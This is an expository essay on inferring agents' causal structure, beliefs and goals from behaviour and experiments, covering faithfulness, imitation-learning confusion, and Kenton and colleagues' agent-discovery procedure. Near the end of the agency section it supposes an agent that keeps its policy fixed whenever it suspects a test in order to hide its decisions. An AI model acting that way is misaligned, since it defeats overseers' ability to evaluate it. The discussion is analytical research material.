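Suppose an agent sees an observation O, which is 0 or 1, and privately tosses a fair coin U, also 0 or 1. An oblivious agent ignores O and sets its action to U. A responsive agent sets its action to "O exclusive-or U", which is 1 if O and U differ and 0 if they match, so changing O would change its action whatever the coin shows. Yet both agents choose 1 half the time when O = 0 and half the time when O = 1, so their records look alike. They would still look alike if the observer set O, because the coin is still fair and hidden. The agents' behaviour therefore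 identifies neither the arrow from O to the action nor the function that determines the action.

*Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models* (Bongers, Peters and colleagues, 2016) uses this pair, with values −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, to show that models with different graphs can agree under every hard intervention. The agents differ only in counterfactuals. If O was 1 and the agent chose 1, the oblivious agent would certainly still have chosen 1 had O been 0, while the responsive agent would certainly have chosen 0. Emadi shows in *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) that m separate decisions of this kind give 2^m models that no hard intervention can tell apart, or 1,024 for ten decisions.

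*Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2022) treats the random term as a switch among four fixed responses: always 0, always 1, copy the observation, or do the opposite. The oblivious agent splits its time equally between always 0 and always 1, and the responsive agent alternates between copying and doing the opposite. An agent could also mix all four responses, and a single free number describes where it lies between these two extremes.

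By the same method, the report makes a difference to the choice of the traveller at the bridge on between 38 and 62 per cent of trips. The share is 38 per cent if a good report never puts the traveller off crossing, and 62 per cent if it does so as often as the crossing probabilities allow.

Recording another variable can narrow the range, as Gresele and colleagues also show. Suppose the observer has a log of the coin tosses and the actions, but not the observations. If the action always matches the coin, the agent must be oblivious, since a responsive agent's action would differ from the coin whenever O was 1. But U often stands for everything the observer failed to record, in which case no such log exists.

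### Assuming that causes leave correlations

The standard way to exclude the responsive agent is to assume faithfulness, which means that every independence in the data comes from a separation in the causal graph (Marx, Gretton and Mooij, 2020, *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions*). Under faithfulness, if the action is independent of the observation, no arrow runs from the observation to the action.

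The usual argument for faithfulness is that violations require an exact balance. If the responsive agent's coin landed on 1 with probability 0.51, the agent would choose 1 on 51 per cent of trials when O = 0 and on 49 per cent when O = 1, so the action's dependence on O would be visible in the data. Marx and colleagues cite a proof that, in two common classes of model, the violations have measure zero. In practice, near-violations cause much the same trouble, because an observer would need about 10,000 trials for this two-point gap to reach two standard errors. *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (2012) studies the stronger assumption that dependences are large enough to detect, and finds that it can be quite restrictive even with three variables.

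The argument also depends on nothing pushing a system towards the exact balance. This assumption is risky for agents, which may have reasons to create that balance. For example, someone who encrypts a message with a one-time pad combines each bit with a secret fair coin flip by exclusive-or. Each output bit then depends on the message, but an eavesdropper who sees only the output learns nothing about the message, as the sender intends.

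Agents that keep something steady are a more ordinary case. *When causation does not imply correlation* (Kennaway, 2015) simulates a simple controller that works like a car's cruise control. It measures only the speed and adjusts the throttle to cancel the effect of hills.

| Pair of variables | Direct causal link? | Correlation in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Throttle and speed | Yes, in both directions | 0.002 |
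| Hills and speed | Yes | 0.043 |
| Hills and throttle | No | −0.999 |

Kennaway treats correlations below about 0.05 as indistinguishable from zero. An observer who relied on faithfulness would therefore conclude that the controller senses the hills and does not sense the speed, when the opposite is true. Neither small changes to the controller nor a longer recording would remove the problem.

Kennaway concludes that no method that assumes faithfulness can be applied to such systems. That conclusion is too strong if the observer can choose what to measure. In the simulation, the *rate of change* of the throttle is exactly proportional to the error in the speed, so an observer who recorded that rate instead of the throttle's position would see the connection. Noisy or infrequent measurements could still hide the connection.

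Marx and colleagues propose a weaker assumption that allows for exclusive-or relationships, and they look for these by testing variables in pairs. Their test would detect the responsive agent if the observer could record the coin, because O and U together determine the action even though neither predicts it alone. If O is also a fair coin, each of the three variables is the exclusive-or of the other two, and the observer can't tell from the data alone which one is the effect. For an agent, it must be the action, which comes last. The weaker assumption doesn't help if the coin stays hidden.

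### Why one action cannot show how many steps preceded it

Suppose the observer knows that the observation does affect the action. The next thing to find out is what happens in between. Let the observation produce a belief, the belief a goal and the goal an action, each with its own random term:

B = f(O, U₁), G = g(B, U₂), A = h(G, U₃).

Substituting the first two equations into the third gives

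A = h(g(f(O, U₁), U₂), U₃).

This is one function of O and one combined random term, (U₁, U₂, U₃). Bongers and colleagues call the operation marginalisation and prove that it preserves all the interventional and counterfactual distributions of the remaining variables, under conditions that every model without loops meets. The observer could therefore learn the same things about O and A whether the model has two hidden steps, twenty or none.

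So someone who watches only one action can't tell whether the randomness enters in the belief or in the choice. The original traveller always has a belief of 0.8 after a good report and is a little erratic in acting on it. Another traveller might reach a firm conclusion each time, deciding that the bridge is open after 88 per cent of good reports and 50 per cent of bad ones, and always act on it. The second traveller would cross as often as the first after each kind of report.

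Even an observer who could see the steps might not learn their order. Emadi considers systems in which a fair coin sets one variable and every other variable copies its single direct cause. The variables always agree, so each row of the records is all zeros or all ones. With five variables, 625 different graphs produce exactly these records. An observer who also had precise timings could rule out many of the graphs.

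### When a hidden belief restricts the table

A hidden belief can leave a trace in the frequencies if it has only a few possible values. Suppose the observation affects the action only through a belief B with k values. Then

P(a | o) = Σ_b P(b | o) P(a | b).

Each row of the table gives the action probabilities after one observation. Every row is a weighted average of the same k sets of action probabilities, one for each belief, so the table has rank at most k.

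Suppose the traveller can now receive a good, mixed or bad report, and can cross, wait or take the long way.

| Report | Cross | Wait | Long way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Mixed | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Bad | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The middle row is the average of the other two, so the table has rank 2. A traveller who only thinks "open" or "closed" could have produced it by thinking "open" after every good report, half the mixed ones and none of the bad ones. If the middle row were (0.50, 0.25, 0.25), the rank would be 3 and no belief with two values could explain the table.

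The table does not determine what the traveller does under each belief. In the account just given, a traveller who thinks "open" acts with the probabilities in the top row, (0.80, 0.10, 0.10). But (0.92, 0.08, 0) serves as well, if the traveller thinks "open" after five in six good reports and five in twelve mixed ones. The top row is then

5/6 × (0.92, 0.08, 0) + 1/6 × (0.20, 0.20, 0.60) = (0.80, 0.10, 0.10).

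The probabilities are partially identified. A traveller who thinks "open" crosses with a probability between 0.80 and 0.92, and one who thinks "closed" crosses with a probability between 0 and 0.20. A value outside either range would make some other probability negative.

A rank of 2 also does not prove that the belief has two values, or that there is a belief, because a traveller with a separate habit for each report could have the same table by coincidence. The test can rule out a k-valued belief only when the table has more than k rows and more than k columns. With two reports and two actions, as in the original example, every table passes for k = 2. The test also does not restrict an agent whose belief is a probability that can take a different value after every report.

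### Three actions from one belief

The observer can learn much more by watching several actions that come from the same belief. Suppose that, after a particular report, the traveller privately concludes that the bridge is open or that it is closed, then decides whether to set out for the bridge, whether to leave the extra food at home, and whether to tell a friend to expect an early arrival. Each of these three choices is "yes" with probability p under one conclusion and q under the other, and the choices are independent given the conclusion.

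Over many trips, the observer finds that each choice is "yes" 55 per cent of the time, each pair of choices is "yes" together 42.5 per cent of the time, and all three are "yes" 36.85 per cent of the time. These are the averages of x, x² and x³, where x is p on some trips and q on the others. Both p and q satisfy x² = sx − t, where s = p + q and t = pq. Averaging this equation, and then averaging it again after multiplying through by x, gives

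0.425 = 0.55s − t,
0.3685 = 0.425s − 0.55t.

The solution is s = 1.1 and t = 0.18, so the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2. Each conclusion must occur on half the trips to produce an average of 0.55. With only two choices, the observer would have only the first equation, and many pairs of probabilities would fit it.

Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, give a general version, based on a theorem by the mathematician Joseph Kruskal. Let a hidden variable have r values, and let three actions have κ₁, κ₂ and κ₃ options. If the actions are independent given the hidden variable, the data generally identify all the probabilities, up to relabelling, provided that

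min(r, κ₁) + min(r, κ₂) + min(r, κ₃) ≥ 2r + 2.

Three yes-or-no actions are enough for a hidden variable with two values, since 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. If the variable has three values, three actions with three options each are enough, and so are five yes-or-no actions. Just counting unknowns can mislead. Allman and colleagues describe a model with 14 unknowns, built from a hidden variable with three values and four yes-or-no answers. The data supply 15 free numbers, yet infinitely many settings of the unknowns fit them.

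"Generally" means that the exceptions have measure zero. For example, the method fails if the traveller behaves the same way under both conclusions. "Up to relabelling" means that the observer can identify two states of mind but can't tell which one is "open". Nor can the observer tell whether the hidden variable is a belief, a mood or a liking for bridges, and separating beliefs from preferences takes further assumptions. The observer must also know the number of hidden values in advance, because Allman and colleagues do not cover how to find it.

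The hardest condition to meet is that actions are independent given the belief. Someone who has told a friend to expect an early arrival has a new reason to take the bridge. Habits can also link one action directly to the next. Actions also change what an agent knows. For example, a traveller finds out whether the bridge is open by walking to it, but not by taking the long way.

Allman and colleagues partly relax the condition with a result for hidden Markov models, which lets the hidden state change over time as long as each new state depends only on the last one and each action depends only on the current state. For a state with two values, three consecutive yes-or-no actions are then generally enough. The result applies to a traveller whose confidence drifts on its own, but not to one who learns from the outcomes of earlier choices, as most agents worth studying do.

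Recent work on inferring mental states often uses labelled data to avoid the problem that any finite record of behaviour fits many combinations of mental states. Doering and colleagues note this problem and train their model on simulated pedestrians whose beliefs and preferences they already know. They don't claim that the model could discover these from behaviour alone.

### What the agent sees and the observer does not

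Something that the agent sees and the observer doesn't can suggest an arrow where there is none, whereas the coin conceals an arrow that exists. Suppose a traveller ignores the reports and looks at the river, crossing with probability 0.9 when the water is low and 0.1 when it is high. The water is high half the time. Reports are good 80 per cent of the time when the water is low and 20 per cent of the time when it is high. An observer with no record of the river will see the traveller cross after 74 per cent of good reports and 26 per cent of bad ones, and will probably conclude that the traveller takes the reports seriously. Faithfulness doesn't prevent this mistake. The observer needs the separate assumption that nothing unrecorded affects both the report and the choice.

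Galles and Pearl (1995), in *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects*, consider someone who has to take over from the expert operator of a production plant. The newcomer has watched the expert for a long time and knows which dials the expert consults, but could read only some of them. If the plant slows down after the expert opens a valve, the valve may have caused the slowdown, or the expert may have opened it because a hidden dial showed that a slowdown was coming. Galles and Pearl give a fast procedure for deciding, from the causal graph alone, whether the available records are enough to work out the effect of an action. They can be enough even without the hidden dial's readings. For example, if the valve affects output only through the flow of coolant, and the hidden dial is connected to the flow only through the valve, the newcomer can use records of the flow to work out the valve's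 effect.

In imitation learning, a program learns to act from recordings of an expert's behaviour, and it can easily copy the wrong thing. The main example in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) is a program that learns to drive from images of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The program learns to brake when the light is on. This matches the recordings very well, because a driver who was braking a moment ago is usually still braking. On the road the program drives badly, because the light will not come on until the program brakes. An identical program trained with the dashboard covered learns to respond to pedestrians and drives well.

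More information can make an imitator perform worse even as it predicts the expert better. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and others in which two programs learned to drive in a video game, and one also received the car's recent path. That program predicted the expert's actions better in recordings it had not seen, but it drove only about half as far as the other and had nearly twice as many collisions.

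De Haan and colleagues also tried to find the causes of an expert's actions from recordings alone. They used a simple control task with two true causes and one irrelevant variable, the expert's previous action. A standard test counts a variable as a cause if it gives extra information about the current action once the previous state and action are known. The true causes gave 0.013 and 0.019 bits of extra information, and the irrelevant variable gave 0.027, so the test in effect found no causes. The test relies on faithfulness, which fails here because the previous state and action completely determine the current state. The current state therefore adds no information about the current action, even though the expert is responding to it. The researchers had to find the causes by experiment instead.

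In the driving example, the pedestrian is visible in the images, so the program has the information it needs but uses the wrong part of it. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) also covers cases in which the expert sees something the imitator does not. In its version of the example, the hazard is a hidden common cause of the braking and the light. If the hazard never appears in the recordings, the imitator can't learn to respond to it, however well it separates causes from side effects.

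Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion in Observations*, assume that nothing of this kind is missing. Their simulated robot learned to pick up a cube with one arm and pass it to the other, in scenes that also contained six irrelevant cubes. When the researchers removed the irrelevant cubes, its performance dropped sharply. They greatly reduced the problem by learning which parts of the image the expert's actions depended on. Their method relies on the expert using only what is in the image, which is a fair assumption about a program with known inputs. Someone studying a person could not check it from the recordings.

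Causal confusion remains common. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists driving programs that learn that a stopped car stays stopped, and programs that repeat their previous action. Some researchers blame such failures not on causal confusion but on the imitator's own mistakes, which lead it into unfamiliar situations. Whichever explanation is right, each case has so far needed its own fix, and nobody has shown that a fix for one case works on another. The general remedy goes beyond watching alone and takes much of the expert's time, because the imitator acts and the expert is repeatedly asked what to do in the situations that result.

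## What do experiments reveal about which variables are decisions and goals?

When the consequences of finding the bridge closed became worse, the traveller with beliefs crossed less often, while the one with two memorised rules carried on as before. Kenton and colleagues base their definition of agency on this difference. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not grow if the pipe were wider.

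This definition leads to a procedure for drawing an influence diagram from experiments. The experimenter starts with a list of variables and doesn't know which are decisions or utilities, or whether there are any agents. Observation alone would rarely settle these questions, so the experimenter changes how parts of the system work and records what else changes.

### Changes the agent knows about

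A mechanised SCM gives every ordinary variable a mechanism node, which represents the function or probabilities that determine it. The mechanism of a decision is its decision rule. An arrow from one mechanism node to another means that changing how the first variable works changes how the second works. These arrows can form loops, since two players' decision rules can each depend on the other's.

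An intervention on a mechanism node takes place before the agents choose their policies, and they know about it, so they can adapt. Hammond and colleagues call this a pre-policy intervention. A post-policy intervention changes the value of an ordinary variable after the agents have chosen, so they cannot adapt. For example, if an experimenter moves a mouse's cheese in every trial, the mouse can learn the new location. If the experimenter moves it once, after the mouse has settled into a routine, the mouse will go to the old location.

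An intervention can have quite different effects depending on whether the agents know about it before they act. In the job market described earlier, suppose that half of all workers are hard-working and that someone sends every worker to university. If the firm doesn't know, Hammond and colleagues find that the worker's expected payoff can be as low as −1.5 or as high as 3.5, depending on the equilibrium. The low figure comes from an equilibrium in which no worker would have gone to university and the firm would have rejected any graduate. If the firm knows in advance, it realises that a degree no longer indicates whether a worker is hard-working. Hiring a graduate is then worth 0.5 to the firm on average and refusing one is worth −0.5, so it hires them all and the worker's expected payoff is 3.5.

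### The mouse on the ice

Kenton and colleagues' main example is a mouse in the middle square of a row of three. It chooses to go left or right (D), which affects its position (X), which affects whether it gets the cheese (U). The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left.

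By going right, the mouse gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. By going left, it gets the cheese with probability 0.3. In general, going right is better by

(2p − 1)(2q − 1),

which is positive when p and q are both above one half or both below it. The table shows what the mouse does when the experimenter changes the ice or the cheese and gives it time to learn. It assumes that the mouse goes right whenever the two directions are equally good.

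| What the experimenter does | Chance of cheese, going right | Chance of cheese, going left | Mouse's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (p = 0.75, q = 0.9) | 0.7 | 0.3 | Right |
| Puts the cheese mostly on the left (q = 0.1) | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |
| Makes the ice usually carry the mouse the wrong way (p = 0.25) | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |
| Hands out cheese by coin toss, wherever the mouse is, with p at 0.75 or 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Right |
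| Places the mouse by coin toss, whatever it chooses, with q at 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Right |

Moving the cheese or altering the ice changes the mouse's decision rule. The graph therefore has arrows to the rule from the mechanism of U (where the cheese tends to be) and the mechanism of X (how the ice works).

The coin tosses show which of these the mouse cares about for its own sake. When the cheese no longer depends on the mouse's position, the mouse stops responding to the ice, so its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese. The corresponding test for the cheese is to cut off everything that getting cheese leads to. In this model it leads to nothing further, so the mouse still responds to the cheese. It stops responding to the cheese when its choice no longer affects its position, which shows that it was adapting because of the effects its choice would have. Kenton and colleagues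 call an arrow that passes both tests *terminal*, so the arrow from the cheese mechanism is terminal and the arrow from the ice mechanism is not.

The test records only whether the rule changes, so a mouse that hated cheese would produce the same graph. The experimenter could tell the two mice apart by which way each one went.

### From experiments to a labelled graph

The full procedure works for any list of variables whose values and mechanisms the experimenter can measure and set.

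1. Take two nodes, W and V, from among the variables and their mechanisms. Fix every node except V, then change W alone. If V's distribution changes under any setting of the other nodes, draw an arrow from W to V. Do this for every ordered pair. This is the "leave-one-out" step, and it works even if the graph has loops.
2. Check that each variable has an arrow from exactly one mechanism node and that no variable has an arrow into a mechanism. If the check fails, the graph is not a mechanised SCM and the procedure stops.
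3. For each arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V, change the mechanisms of the variables that W directly affects, so that they ignore W. See whether V's mechanism still responds to W's. Then do the same for the variables that V directly affects. Label the arrow terminal if the response survives when W is cut off and disappears when V is cut off.
4. For each terminal arrow, mark V as a decision and W as a utility. Every variable that remains is a chance variable.
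5. Give decisions and utilities the same owner if terminal arrows connect them, directly or through a chain.

In the mouse example, this produces one agent, whose decision is D and whose utility is U.

The procedure can correct mistakes in diagrams that look reasonable. In actor-critic learning, a common design in reinforcement learning, a "critic" estimates how much reward each action will bring and an "actor" uses those estimates to choose actions. Kenton and colleagues show that the procedure finds two agents in this system. The critic's rule responds directly to a change in how the environment works, while the actor's rule responds only through the critic's, so together they learn to influence the environment and adapt when it changes. A modeller might instead treat the critic as the only agent, with accurate estimates as its goal, but that diagram would wrongly imply that the system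 has no incentive to influence its environment.

Kenton and colleagues' other main application is the recommendation system described earlier, which might shift users' opinions to get more clicks. Everitt and colleagues suggested rewarding it for *predicted* clicks instead, using a model of the user's original opinions. On the ordinary influence diagram, this removes the incentive to change anyone's mind. But if the developers fitted the prediction model to past data, different responses to recommendations would have changed that data, and therefore the predictions and the system's policy. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the system may then still be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way. The ordinary diagram is the same wherever the prediction model came from, so settling the question requires mechanism nodes, which show whether the predictions depend on how people respond.

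### What the theorem assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure returns the correct graph, with the right decisions, utilities and owners, under five assumptions.

| Assumption | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Directed paths link each agent's decisions and utilities into one group, separate from every other agent's | Two agents who share a utility look like one agent |
| Every agent plays a best response in every situation, including after each change of mechanism | An agent that doesn't notice a change keeps its old policy, and its decision looks like a chance variable |
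| Each agent breaks ties between equally good rules in a fixed order | Switches made for no reason look like responses to the experiment |
| Only decisions have mechanisms with terminal arrows into them | A chance variable whose mechanism depends on something downstream looks like a decision |
| The experimenter can make any variable follow any deterministic function of its direct causes | The available changes may be too small to alter the best policy |

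The proof shows why the experimenter can detect any real decision under these assumptions. The experimenter makes every variable on the path from the decision to the utility copy the one before it, so that choosing 1 gives a utility of 1 and choosing 0 gives a utility of 0. The agent chooses 1. The experimenter then reverses the final step, and the agent switches to 0. The procedure therefore needs a wide choice of interventions. If the experimenter could only vary p between 0.6 and 0.9, the mouse would keep going right, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the ice didn't matter.

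Ties matter because the procedure deliberately creates them. When the mouse's choice has no effect on its position, left and right are equally good. If the mouse happened to go left whenever the cheese was mostly on the left, it would seem to respond to the cheese's location even after the cut. The cheese arrow would then lose its terminal label, and the graph would no longer contain an agent.

The best-response assumption is sometimes stronger than necessary. The traveller in the original bridge example violates it, because the traveller is more likely to choose the option that pays more but doesn't always do so. But its probability of crossing changes when the payoffs change, and stays at 0.5 when crossing and taking the long way lead to the same result, so the procedure would still mark its choice as a decision and its payoff as a utility.

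Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption about separate groups rules out some ordinary situations. If a robot wants whatever a person wants, the procedure assigns all their decisions to a single agent. The procedure can also miss an agent. Suppose Ann's choice affects only Bob's utility, while Bob's choice affects both his own utility and Ann's. Ann might still choose her policy based on how she expects Bob to respond, but the procedure labels her decision and her utility as chance variables.

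The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that only decisions have incoming terminal arrows, which means that nothing except a decision adapts for the sake of its effects. This is close to the definition of agency, so the theorem is better evidence that the procedure will find real agents than that everything it finds is an agent. With weaker assumptions, the procedure still finds decisions whose consequences matter enough to the agent, but it may produce false positives.

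### Which rules matter to a decision

The arrows between mechanisms correspond to an older idea in game theory. Daphne Koller and Brian Milch, the computer scientists who introduced MAIDs, called one decision rule *strategically relevant* to another if changing the first can change the best choice for the second. In the version with a toll-keeper, the keeper's rule for sending reports is strategically relevant to the traveller's rule for crossing.

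Koller and Milch also gave a test that uses only the graph, which later work extended from decision rules to the mechanisms of all variables. The mechanism of Y is relevant to a decision D if an imaginary new cause of Y could still carry information about the agent's utilities downstream of D, once D and everything the agent observes are known. In the bridge example, a traveller who has seen a good report would still want to know how reliable reports are, so the mechanism of the report is relevant. If the traveller could see the bridge itself, the reliability of the reports would no longer matter.

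Kenton and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the experiments show an arrow into a decision's mechanism exactly when this test predicts one. A modeller with an influence diagram can therefore work out which arrows the experiments should show. Any mismatch means the diagram is wrong or an assumption has failed.

Relevance is always judged with the other mechanisms held fixed. In the job market, the firm's payoffs affect how it hires, which affects whether a worker should go to university. But once the worker knows the hiring rule, also knowing the firm's payoffs doesn't help the worker decide, so there is no direct arrow from those payoffs to the worker's rule.

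Hammond and colleagues extend relevance to other standards of rationality, and the arrows can change with the standard. For example, workers know their own temperament, so the proportion of lazy workers in the population is irrelevant to their choice if, as Kenton and colleagues assume, agents choose well in every situation. Under the weaker standard of Nash equilibrium, a policy only has to do well on average. If there are no lazy workers, any plan for what a lazy worker would do is as good as any other, so the proportion becomes relevant.

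Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, ask how few variables need to be intervened on to remove a dependence between mechanisms. This number is a rough measure of how robust a strategic dependence is. In the job market example, one variable is enough, because if every worker has to go to university, the firm's best hiring rule no longer depends on the workers' policy.

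Strategic relevance also limits the common assumption in causal machine learning that changing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged. This is reasonable for physical laws. For example, altitude affects temperature in the same way in every country. But the assumption fails for an agent's decision rule, which changes when any mechanism relevant to it changes.

### Thermostats, trained policies and the choice of variables

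Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. An existing thermostat will still switch the heater on when the room is cold, so the thermostat is not an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition. But if its designers had known about the change, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. The same goes for most policies trained by reinforcement learning. They are frozen once training ends and will not adapt if their actions start to have different effects, but training with that change would have produced a different policy.

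*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) also denies that a thermostat is an agent, but its reason is that a thermostat only compares the temperature with a setting and never appraises what is significant. Kenton and colleagues' answer has the advantage of being testable, at least where the design or training can be repeated. It is less helpful to someone dealing with the finished system, because retraining a policy under different conditions shows what the training process selected for, and the frozen policy might pursue something else in a new setting. Frozen policies also vary widely, and one that takes written instructions as input could adapt to a change if somebody described it, much as a person would.

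In an online discussion of Kenton and colleagues' paper, Ryan Carey, who co-wrote *Agent Incentives*, asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. Tom Everitt, who co-wrote both papers, replied that evolution would have produced different reflexes in a different environment, so he attributed the decision to evolution, much as a thermostat's behaviour can be attributed to its designers. He distinguished such cases from "proper agents", such as humans, who can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. Most people seem to have this distinction in mind when they ask whether something is an agent, but the formal definition does not yet include it.

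The labels also depend on which variables the experimenter lists. Kenton and colleagues consider three variables: a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it, and whether its readings are correct. When all three are listed, the blueprint is a decision and the correctness of the readings is the utility. The thermometer becomes the decision if only the blueprint is left out, and the utility if only the correctness of the readings is left out.

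*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) uses this result as part of an argument that there is no fact about whether a system is an agent until someone chooses a frame, which includes a boundary around the system and a standard for what counts as adapting. A fixed policy, for instance, counts as adapting if its output only has to vary with its input, but not if it must also change how it responds to the same input. Kenton expects that merging variables may change the number of agents but not whether there is one. The thermostat suggests that other changes of frame can affect whether there is an agent, since the answer there depends on whether the frame includes the designers. Still, each of the thermometer graphs correctly predicts the results of experiments on its own variables. Frame-dependence rules out a single list of all the agents in the world, but most uses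 of the method don't need one.

Some researchers prefer to measure goal-directedness by degree than to use a yes-or-no test. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes "maximum entropy goal-directedness", which scores a system by how well its behaviour can be predicted by assuming that it optimises a given utility function. A system scores lowest if it acts at random and highest if it always takes the uniquely best action. Under the original conditions, a mouse that had memorised "go right" would score as high as one that would follow the cheese anywhere, but the experiments in the table would distinguish them.

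Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, criticise this measure and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In one of their examples, a maze contains no cheese, so every route is equally good and wandering looks the same as searching. An experimenter who can add cheese can solve this problem. Their point about how finely to specify a goal is harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Experiments can separate these goals only if the experimenter has listed them and can bring about one without the others, for example by feeding the mouse something else.

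### How many experiments, and on whom?

In another discussion of Kenton and colleagues' paper, Kenton estimated that the time needed grows with the square of the number of variables. The number of pairs to check grows this way, but each pair can require many experiments. One experiment can be enough to establish an arrow, but to establish that there is no arrow from W to V, the leave-one-out step has to try every setting of all the other nodes. With ten yes-or-no variables, there are 90 ordered pairs and 256 settings of the other eight variables for each pair. This excludes mechanisms, which have many more settings than the variables do. For example, a yes-or-no variable with three yes-or-no causes can follow any of 256 deterministic functions.

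Each experiment on a mechanism is also slow, because the mouse has to learn about the new conditions and the experimenter then has to watch it long enough to work out its new rule. Experimenters can use faster methods if they assume more about the graph, and merging variables reduces the number of pairs. Even so, the full procedure is practical mainly for small systems in simulation, where the experimenter can easily reset and retrain the agent. Kenton and colleagues work through their own examples on paper, using systems whose workings they already know.

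Roman Leventov, a commenter on the paper, objected that people often can't intervene on mechanisms in practice. He also argued that reflective agents, including humans, can change their whole policy in response to a single event. An experimenter who meant to change one outcome would then also change the decision rule, making ordinary variables harder to distinguish from mechanisms. Everitt replied to a similar worry about practicality that the work's main value is conceptual, because an experiment that someone could run in principle gives a disputed diagram a definite meaning. This is a fair defence of the definition, and the actor-critic example supports it, but it is a weaker defence of the claim that the method discovers agents from data.

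With people, announcing a change may work as well as making one, because a decision rule depends on what the agent thinks has changed. Mishra and colleagues analyse interventions that only some of the players know about, including false ones. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, Alice and Bob each serve one year if both cooperate and two years if both defect. If only one defects, the defector goes free and the other serves five years. Someone falsely tells Alice that both will go free if both cooperate. She now has a reason to cooperate if she expects Bob to, while Bob, who was told nothing, still defects. If Alice is indifferent and picks at random, their expected total sentence rises from 4 years to 4.5.

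An experimenter could use announcements like this to test many changes easily, but only while the agent believes them. An unwilling agent could ignore them, or keep its policy the same whenever it suspected a test. The experimenter would then find no arrows into the agent's decision rule and would conclude that its choices, like the size of the rock, are not decisions. Yet the agent might well be playing a best response in a larger game that includes the experimenter.

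## Can an agent's beliefs be told apart from its preferences?

An experimenter may establish that a traveller chooses its route for the payoff and still not know what it believes or how much it has to gain. A traveller who doubts that the bridge is open but would hardly mind finding it closed can behave just like one who trusts that it is open and would mind a lot. The table compares the traveller from the original example with a more doubtful one, both with β = 1.

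| | Original traveller | Doubtful traveller |
|---|---|---|
| Belief after a good report | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Belief after a bad report | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Gain if the bridge is open (v) | 3 | 4 |
| Loss if it is closed (c) | 2 | 1 |
| Expected payoff of crossing, good report | 0.8 × 5 − 2 = 2 | 0.6 × 5 − 1 = 2 |
| Expected payoff of crossing, bad report | 0.4 × 5 − 2 = 0 | 0.2 × 5 − 1 = 0 |
| Probability of crossing, good and bad report | 0.88 and 0.50 | 0.88 and 0.50 |

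Someone who sees only reports and crossings cannot tell these two apart, or distinguish them from many others, because the records supply two numbers and the model has five unknowns. Lowering both of a traveller's beliefs by 0.1, adding 0.5 to v and subtracting 0.5 from c leaves the value of crossing unchanged after either report. Doubling v and c while halving β also leaves the choices unchanged. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, notes the same trade-off between reward size and noise.

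### What a toll and a bonus add

Suppose the observer can change the stakes by known amounts. A toll t is due whenever the traveller chooses the bridge, open or not. A bonus m goes to the traveller only if it chooses the bridge and finds it open. If payments are in the same units as v and c, the formula becomes

log-odds of crossing = β[b(S)(v + c) − c − t + b(S)m].

Each unit of toll lowers the log-odds by β, because the traveller is certain to pay it, but each unit of bonus raises them by only βb(S), because the traveller expects to receive it with probability b(S). The observer can now work out all five unknowns. Let L(1) and L(0) be the log-odds after good and bad reports when there is no toll or bonus.

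1. The fall in the log-odds per unit of toll is β.
2. The rise per unit of bonus, divided by β, is b(S). Measuring it after each kind of report gives both beliefs.
3. The two original log-odds then give the preferences:

v + c = [L(1) − L(0)] / (β[b(1) − b(0)]),

c = b(1)(v + c) − L(1)/β.

For the original traveller, a toll of 1 lowers the log-odds by 1, so β = 1. A bonus of 1 raises the log-odds by 0.8 after a good report and 0.4 after a bad one. Because β = 1, these increases equal the traveller's beliefs. Then v + c = 2/0.4 = 5, so c = 0.8 × 5 − 2 = 2 and v = 3.

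The toll alone cannot distinguish the two travellers, since they have the same β. The bonus can, because it raises the doubtful traveller's log-odds by only 0.6 after a good report. In practice, the difference is easier to detect after bad reports. After a good report, both travellers already cross most of the time, and a bonus of 1 takes their probabilities of crossing to 0.943 and 0.931. The observer would need about 1,700 trips for that gap to reach two standard errors. After a bad report, the same bonus takes the probabilities to 0.60 and 0.55, and about 400 trips are enough. With a bonus of 5, the probabilities after a bad report are 0.88 and 0.73, and fewer than 30 trips are enough.

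The last step divides by b(1) − b(0), so it fails if the traveller's beliefs don't depend on the report. A traveller who always thinks the bridge is as likely to be open as closed values crossing at (v − c)/2. Such a traveller with v = 3 and c = 2 therefore behaves the same as one with v = 10 and c = 9 at every toll and every bonus. The observer can still recover β and the belief.

Even when the method works, it measures v and c relative to the long way, which the model assumes has utility 0. If a traveller has v = 4 and c = 1 but enjoys the long way and values it at 1, the observer will report v = 3 and c = 2. This error matters only if someone also changes the long way.

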